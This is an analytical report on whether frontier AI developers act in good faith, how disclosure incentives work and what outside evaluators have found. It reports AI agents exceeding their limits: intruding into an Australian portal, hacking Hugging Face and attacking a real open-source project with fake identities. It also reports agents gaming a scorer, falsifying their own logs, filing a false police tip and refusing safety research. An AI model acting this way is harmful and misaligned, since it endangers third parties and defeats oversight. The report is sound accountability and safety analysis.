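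In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The complaint is fair even though this tip did no harm. A more plausible tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person, and they would not have been told for two months that an AI had made it up.

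The tip also came before Anthropic's August statement. If nobody at the company had noticed it by then, the statement was honest but poorly supported, because Anthropic hadn't yet looked closely enough at what its models were doing.

OpenAI was no quicker. On 18 June one of its agents, while looking for figures on public spending on medicines, gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened private files. Australian authorities said the agent didn't reach anyone's personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The first delay may reflect the limits of OpenAI's monitoring at the time. The next 30 days are harder to excuse, although the company probably needed some of them to work out what had happened.

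Developers' tests can also miss problems that ordinary use soon reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model the company had trained for long tasks. When a limited number of staff used the model, it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. It responded well, but a safety case written shortly before the trial would have relied on the tests that missed these failures.

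### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the breach, "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The state accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

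OpenAI rejects this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one.

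The state's most striking figure came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on any of the claims. Pusateri's point about other labs is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to whether it misled the public, which depends on what OpenAI said about its testing and what its staff knew at the time.

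The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit's discovery stage, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account from the public.

### Honesty, diligence or competence?

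Good faith means honesty and diligence, so a developer that fails through incompetence can still have acted in good faith. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each case and the evidence that could confirm or overturn it.

| Case | What most likely failed | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI releases a model above its own limit | Honesty about what the limit meant | Any record of an exemption for coding models from before the test |
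| Google's account of Deep Think | Honesty or competence | A comparison of the model files |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Diligence | Early drafts of the disputed clause |
| Anthropic's late discussion of Mythos | Diligence, if anything | The date on which it judged the model's risk |
| Claude's false police tip | Competence in restraining the model, and diligence in watching it | Monitoring records from July onwards |
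| OpenAI's intrusion in Australia | The same, plus diligence in telling the victim | Internal messages from 11 August to 10 September |
| OpenAI's September escape | Competence | Very little, since OpenAI has admitted the error |
| California's allegations | Honesty and diligence, if they are true | Documents that a court could order OpenAI to produce |

The weakened pause pledges don't fit anywhere in this table. A company that openly drops a promise has been honest, and may be as diligent and competent as before, but people who relied on the promise have still lost the assurance it gave them. Good faith doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on what it finds.

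Developers hold nearly all the evidence in the last column, and most of the incidents are public only because a company disclosed them. These disclosures are good evidence that something went wrong, because companies rarely invent embarrassing failures. The disclosures set a minimum for the number of failures, and sometimes they show that a particular assurance was false, as OpenAI's did in September. They can't show how common failures are, which also depends on the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control in a thousand runs would be far more alarming than eighty in a hundred million.

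Disclosures also do not allow a fair comparison between companies. A developer that searches a year of records and reports 80 incidents will look worse than one that never searches. California used OpenAI's own figure against it, and even if this was justified, it gives other developers a reason to search less thoroughly or report less.

Sorting by cause has a similar bias. A company can fairly easily admit that it failed to solve a difficult technical problem, but it is much harder to admit that it wasn't looking for problems or that it lied. We should therefore expect the record to show many technical failures and few proven lies, whether or not developers are honest. The decisions to hold back are also a selective sample. OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer that overruled its safety team's objections to a release would be unlikely to announce that.

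## Do testing regimes reward the developer with the most rigorous process?

A developer's good faith would matter much less if careful testing were rewarded. If hospitals and banks bought from the developer that tested its models best, insurers charged it less, investors valued it more highly and regulators approved its releases sooner, even a purely self-interested developer would hire good testers and publish what they found.

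Something like this has happened in other industries. In 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains that this let makers of good devices stand out from makers of bad ones. The bureau became Underwriters Laboratories. Brundage and colleagues point out that manufacturers choose to pay for such certification when people avoid products without it. They also note that early aviation leaders championed America's Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

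In AI, the best-known version of the argument is Anthropic's "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists this among the original aims of its safety framework. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, makes the commercial case: "No one says 'we want a less safe product'" (quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). Dario Amodei has also argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage when bidding for work, particularly from governments and regulated industries.

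None of them claims that competition is enough. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical essay, acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't seem to have claimed this, and Brundage and colleagues describe a market that already has auditors. The best-known supporters of relying on self-interest don't say it could replace good faith altogether, but that stronger claim is still worth examining.

### What silence tells a buyer

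Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why a seller might volunteer bad news. In his example, the seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and can't lie about the contents but can say as little as they like. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. So the seller does best by stating the true number, even when it is low. Paul Milgrom reached the same result in the same year.

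The same reasoning works for AI models. Suppose their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own score, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The rest then average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. The average of those remaining falls to 12.5, and this continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

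Now suppose publishing costs a developer 10 points, for the tests, the staff time and the delay. If everyone below 20 keeps quiet, customers will assume that a silent developer scores 10. A developer that scores exactly 20 gets 10 either way, because publishing earns it 20 minus the cost of 10. Only developers that score above 20 publish. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 it reaches 100 and nobody publishes.

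Both results depend on customers being able to check what they read. Grossman assumes they can do this for free, and notes that if buyers cannot learn a product's quality, every product sells at the same price. Without verification, every developer claims 100, customers ignore the claims, and each developer earns 50.

| | Developer scoring 90 earns | Developer scoring 5 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can verify results, and publishing is free | 90 | 5 |
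| Customers can verify results, and publishing costs 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Customers cannot verify results | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, a developer that spent heavily to raise its score from 50 to 90 has wasted its money. Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers face much the same problem without audits, because responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also predicts stronger incentives when companies' safety measures are both disclosed and verified. The argument from self-interest therefore can't replace outside checking, because it only works when someone is checking.

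### When the developer doesn't know either

Verification has limits because a developer may not know its own score. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that customers can't tell a company with something to hide from one that never tested. Suppose publishing is free but only half of the developers have tested their models. The untested models average 50, which raises the average of the silent group. Tested developers that score below about 41 now keep quiet, and customers pay every silent developer about 41, including one that tested its model and found a score of 5.

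It is a realistic worry that a developer could hide unfavorable test results. The Future of Life Institute found no controlled trials of how much developers' flagship models help people cause harm, so a company that ran one privately and disliked the result would look the same as the others.

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find can discourage them from testing. In the example, customers would know that a silent developer hadn't tested, and would pay it 50. A developer that tested would also earn 50 on average, so it would gain nothing from the test. When it could hide a bad result, the same test was worth about 17 points to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing keeps some of its value when publication is compulsory, but companies still test less.

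They add that compulsory publication would clearly be better if the government could also dictate how much testing companies did. Regulators usually know too little to do that well. American rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to run a particular set of hacking puzzles, and a developer that wanted to stay ignorant could run only those.

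The theory also requires customers to notice the results, understand them, and draw the right conclusion when there are none. Dranove and Jin report that most patients don't know that hospital report cards exist. The theory also works best when quality can be expressed as a single number, but a frontier model can be well protected against biological misuse and still lie about its own work.

### Finding more flaws and looking worse

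Suppose two developers each release a model with ten serious flaws. One searches thoroughly and reports the eight it finds, while the other searches quickly and reports the two it finds. A reader who counts the reported flaws will prefer the second model, and so reward the developer that tested less thoroughly.

The ranking is even worse if both developers fix the flaws they find, since the first model then has two flaws left and the second has eight. If customers choose the second, the first developer learns to search less next time or to describe its findings more vaguely. Neither developer has lied, and an auditor who confirmed that every reported flaw was real would not correct the reader's wrong impression, because the reader also needs to know how many flaws each developer missed.

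An outside team can estimate what share of the flaws each developer found. Suppose the team finds five of the original flaws in each model. About four of the five should already be on the first developer's list, but only about one should be on the second's. That suggests the first developer found roughly 80% of its flaws and the second roughly 20%. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some and counting how many tagged fish are in a second catch. Five flaws give only a rough estimate, and it will be too high for both developers if some flaws are easy for everybody to find. The developers also have to hand over their lists before they see the outside team's results.

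*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a standard rating system could help readers compare developers, provided the assessments were similar enough in scope and method. Publishing results in this form would reward the developer that tests better. The paper warns that if evaluators publish nothing, developers face no public pressure to fix serious problems. But developers may also be more willing to give evaluators access if the results stay private.

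### Has candour paid?

The clearest penalty for candour so far is California's use of OpenAI's own incident count in its suit against the company. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose, so that risks come to light early enough to act on. It is difficult to protect a company for reporting a failure without also excusing it for causing the failure.

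Investors will evidently tolerate a company that says its industry might end in catastrophe, but Anthropic's stock market listing doesn't show whether they would reward one for publishing more failed tests than its rivals. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, nearly a third of the company's roughly 300-page prospectus is about risks, including the risk that AI systems could resist being shut down. Investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, as NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports. But companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. The warnings cover general kinds of danger, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they play the danger down.

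Customers have sometimes rewarded a developer for taking a stand. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use of its models, and within days its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) cited this as a sign that putting competitive power ahead of safety may not win over consumers. The refusal also led to a contracting dispute with the government and a court fight, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. But customers could see the refusal without an auditor's help, whereas they can't see how hard a company searched for flaws.

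Customers notice quickly when a model becomes less useful. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and thezvi attributes this largely to a period when its models were worse in practice than rivals'. There is no sign that customers have switched developers on that scale because one had better tests than another.

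Companies' disclosures suggest that they see the market in the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that they disclose less about risks than about capabilities, which help to sell the product. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. If customers assumed the worst when a company published no such evaluation, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabelled box, the other companies would have hurried to publish them too.

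### Racing in both directions

Anthropic's best evidence for a race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its own in September 2023. Some companies also built bioweapons filters that resemble Anthropic's. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* replies that Meta took 17 months to publish a framework, and that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Dubach adds that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks look alike. The timing is consistent with his explanation, since several of these companies had made safety commitments to the White House two months before Anthropic published.

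Anthropic probably had some influence, but a company can copy a rival's framework fairly easily, and everyone can see whether it has one. Competition should work best at spreading visible, easily copied practices like these, and much less well at improving the quality of the testing behind them.

Competition can also pull standards down, as when Anthropic cited its competitors in dropping its pause pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about competitive constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that rivals may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they consider how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose one developer releases a model that lets 30 in 100 amateurs complete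 a dangerous task. A second developer, whose model would let 31 do so, can say that it adds very little risk. This reasoning is fair for any single release, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

Delay is expensive, too. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so two extra months of testing could use up a third of the period in which a model earns most of its money. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky release. A trust with a safety mission provides some protection against this, because it can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But Roberto Tallarita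 of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock, could ally to neutralise the trust's power in a dispute about safety.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a dangerous product harms its buyer, so buyers who learn of the danger will pay less. Much of the harm that people fear from frontier models would fall on others, and even perfect information wouldn't make customers pay for their safety.

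A safeguard against cyberattacks might cost $2 a year per customer, save that customer $1 in expected losses, and save everyone else $9. The safeguard would be worth five times what it costs, but a self-interested customer would pay only $1 for it, however well an auditor had verified that it works. Liability could make developers who omit the safeguard bear some of the $9 in expected losses to others, to the extent that courts can trace the harm and the developer can pay for it.

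Daniela Amodei's remark is therefore truer of some kinds of safety than of others. A business doesn't want a model that deletes its files or leaks its clients' data, and will pay to avoid one. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops somebody else from building a weapon, and may resent the filter if it sometimes blocks legitimate work. So the race to the top should produce reliable models sooner than models that are hard to misuse. Progress on reliability is still valuable, and it may help prevent misuse, since a model that reliably follows its instructions is easier to restrict.

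### Rewarding the paperwork

Some critics agree that testing regimes reward process, and object to them for that reason. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case only a year or two earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left open about 40% of the hazards they had listed and left another 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence accepted the work, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to stop it.

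The Nimrod case is a problem for supporters of outside checking as well as for those who trust manufacturers. The project had a structured argument and an independent adviser, but the customer still paid the contractor for an inadequate document. The customer could have seen how much was missing if it had read the hazard list closely.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. On this view, a more rigorous process can even be a bad sign if all the rigour goes into defending a conclusion the company had already reached.

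Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. Paying someone to argue against the case would partly address Leveson's point. OpenAI does this through its dissenting reports, although the people who write them still work for OpenAI. When something goes wrong, people can also check written assumptions, as OpenAI did after its September escape.

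The same problem arises in any regime that rewards what is easy to record. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial auditors can focus on procedure and miss problems in the system as a whole. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company meets formal measures that do little to make its product safer, and recommends that disclosure rules focus on substantive safety outcomes.

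Measuring outcomes also has problems. According to Dranove and Jin, hospital report cards based on results may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. *Designing Quality Certificates*, by Hui, Jin and Liu, describes how eBay in 2016 removed most customer reports from the criteria for its top-seller badge and added direct measures of what sellers do. Customer reports give more information about the buyer's experience, but luck affects them too, and sellers may make less effort if the badge depends on luck.

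Catastrophes are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After five years, the careless developer has a 95% chance of a clean record, against 99.5% for the careful one. A regulator that relied on outcomes would learn almost nothing before a disaster, so it has to judge the process. It can still choose measures tied to real failures, such as the share of known flaws the developer found first, or how long the developer's monitors took to notice an escape. It is much harder to do well on these measures just by producing more paperwork.

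A regime can also stop rewarding rigor beyond a certain point. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) concludes that when sellers choose which test to take, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Suppose a certificate requires a score of 50 on the earlier scale, and customers see only who has passed. They will expect a certified model to score 75 on average, so a developer that scores 99 earns no more than one that scores 51. Raising the pass mark to 80 would help, but developers would still gain nothing from scoring above 80, and somebody would have to decide how much rigor the pass mark should require.

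### The advantage of size

Large developers find all of this easier to afford. A million-dollar audit would take about 0.003% of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026, but 5% of the $20 million that a smaller company might earn. In the disclosure model, if publishing costs a large developer 1 point and a small one 10, large developers will publish any score above 2, but small ones will publish only scores above 20. A small developer that scores 18 won't publish, and customers will assume it scores 10, so it will look less safe than a large developer that publishes a score of 12.

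This helps explain why critics distrust incumbents who ask for regulation. Briefly quotes an accusation that Anthropic is "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Rules that would suit Anthropic aren't necessarily bad, but the benefit to Anthropic is a good reason to check whether each requirement reduces danger or merely costs money. Voluntary audits have the opposite bias, because they burden only the companies that take part.

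Independent testing can also help newcomers. Dranove and Jin observe that good reviews are especially useful to companies without a strong brand, and cite the conventional wisdom that *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. Buyers already trusted the magazine, so the carmakers didn't have to spend decades building a reputation first. A small AI developer could gain in the same way from a respected evaluator, if it could afford the fee and the evaluator had time to test its model.

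Lawmakers can spare small companies the cost of audits by exempting them. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. An exempt company could soon release models about as capable as the ones that made lawmakers want audits.

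## What have outside evaluators found, and what can their tests not show?

METR, the nonprofit that compared developers' safety frameworks, has also checked some of their safety arguments in detail. An early example is its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and contributes to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic's main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations.

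METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, two months after starting.

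METR agreed that the risk was low. The first draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The most important correction concerned Anthropic's statement to METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on this being true, because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, but Anthropic hadn't looked into the question far enough until METR asked about it.

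METR still had to trust Anthropic to some extent, because it couldn't directly verify the company's estimate of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR considered that estimate material to its conclusion.

METR's 2026 reviews show that it doesn't automatically agree with developers. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to publish something close to the second. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR reached the same conclusion in an updated review that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make. This doesn't show that the risk was high,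 because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But by Buhl and colleagues' definition, a system without a persuasive argument for its safety counts as unsafe.

In March and October 2026, METR also reported finding previously unknown weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

### Testing the models directly

Government testers have mostly examined models and safeguards, not written arguments. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a general way around one of its safeguards, and that it had restructured the safeguard instead of just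 patching the flaw. Findings like these cause little argument because the developer can reproduce the attack.

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Anthropic models often refused to help with the research at all.

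In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's models, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. Both companies had expertise and computing power that few independent evaluators can match, but each was evaluating a competitor, and the models were already publicly available.

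### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored the models. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were capable of this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

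METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them hard to shut down, and it expected that to change within months. According to The Decoder, METR's report also documents dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. No developer's own report could have shown that the problem was industry-wide.

The companies could not veto the joint report, although some had been able to veto earlier METR evaluations. However, any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement. It set a high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.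 Leaving out such claims is normal editing, but it is more worrying that METR names its relationships with the companies as one of the reasons.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent months investigating this with unusually deep access. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, METR received scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of material it considered too sensitive.

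METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI.

METR and Anthropic were measuring different things, so their findings do not contradict each other. Suppose the speed of progress has risen from 1 to 2. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase, the speed without AI would be almost 1.5, so AI makes the work about 1.3 times as fast. AI doubles the speed only if it accounts for the whole increase. METR found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the speed, but it calls them hard to interpret.

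The result surprised METR's team, which hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that the investigators' expectations biased the finding. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. The finding therefore bears directly on what Anthropic has promised to do.

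Outsiders can check little of METR's assessment. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but says it changed its mind several times as more detailed information arrived, so readers would especially want to see the evidence for that conclusion.

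### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The test's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30 to 40% of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages for others in a shared store of software packages. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and some began assigning work to others.

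Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit them, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check, but OpenAI had never built it, so they could have cheated successfully on the first evening.

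As part of this effort, they attacked Hugging Face because they expected it to hold records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon the agents could run their own programs on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Many joined despite noting in their reasoning that this was outside their task. They gained administrator control of some of the company's internal systems and could have rewritten its private code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

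Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. No outside evaluator helped discover the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had some warning. OpenAI later told the investigators that a model had gained administrator access to the shared package store on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

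OpenAI (2026) says it then brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done in the affected networks, and METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, so they no longer had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had shared nearly everything.

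OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. A company that believed the first explanation might lock up its answer keys without addressing the main reason for the attack.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't run themselves because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident. The investigators had also agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which left out many important ones. They didn't examine why training had produced such behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. They also didn't cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, or their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems,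 which continued after 13 July.

Even the transcripts weren't fully reliable, because in at least 96 of them agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

### The UK test that reached a real project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident at the government evaluator two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In a routine test, AI agents had to break into simulated computer networks. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

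In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

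AISI's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, when they saw data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

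In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment reasonable practice, but agreed that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Martin's criticism seems right. AISI had less excuse than most for underestimating these models, since its job is to measure their capabilities.

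The set-up also makes the numbers hard to interpret. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol acted this way in one of 35 runs. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public offers to collaborate, along with instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run could have led to several others.

In later experiments, Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI added a plain statement that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Without outside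 testing, a customer might have been the first to discover this behavior, but AISI discovered it by exposing strangers to an attack they hadn't agreed to.

Like AISI, another outside tester has caused trouble by accident. Anthropic traced four incidents to hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Outside evaluators running dangerous tests can make their own mistakes, so they need containment at least as good as the developer's. After its own incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and planned to have METR review what happened.

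### How often did outsiders change the answer?

Outside evaluators have more often changed the reasons for a developer's conclusion than the conclusion itself. In 2025 METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage after correcting some of the evidence, and AISI's sabotage tests gave developers no reason to change their conclusions. In May 2026 METR rejected an argument but did not show that its conclusion was false. Government testers had the most direct effect, because developers fixed the flaws the testers found. None of these assessments led a developer to announce that a model it had called safe enough was not.

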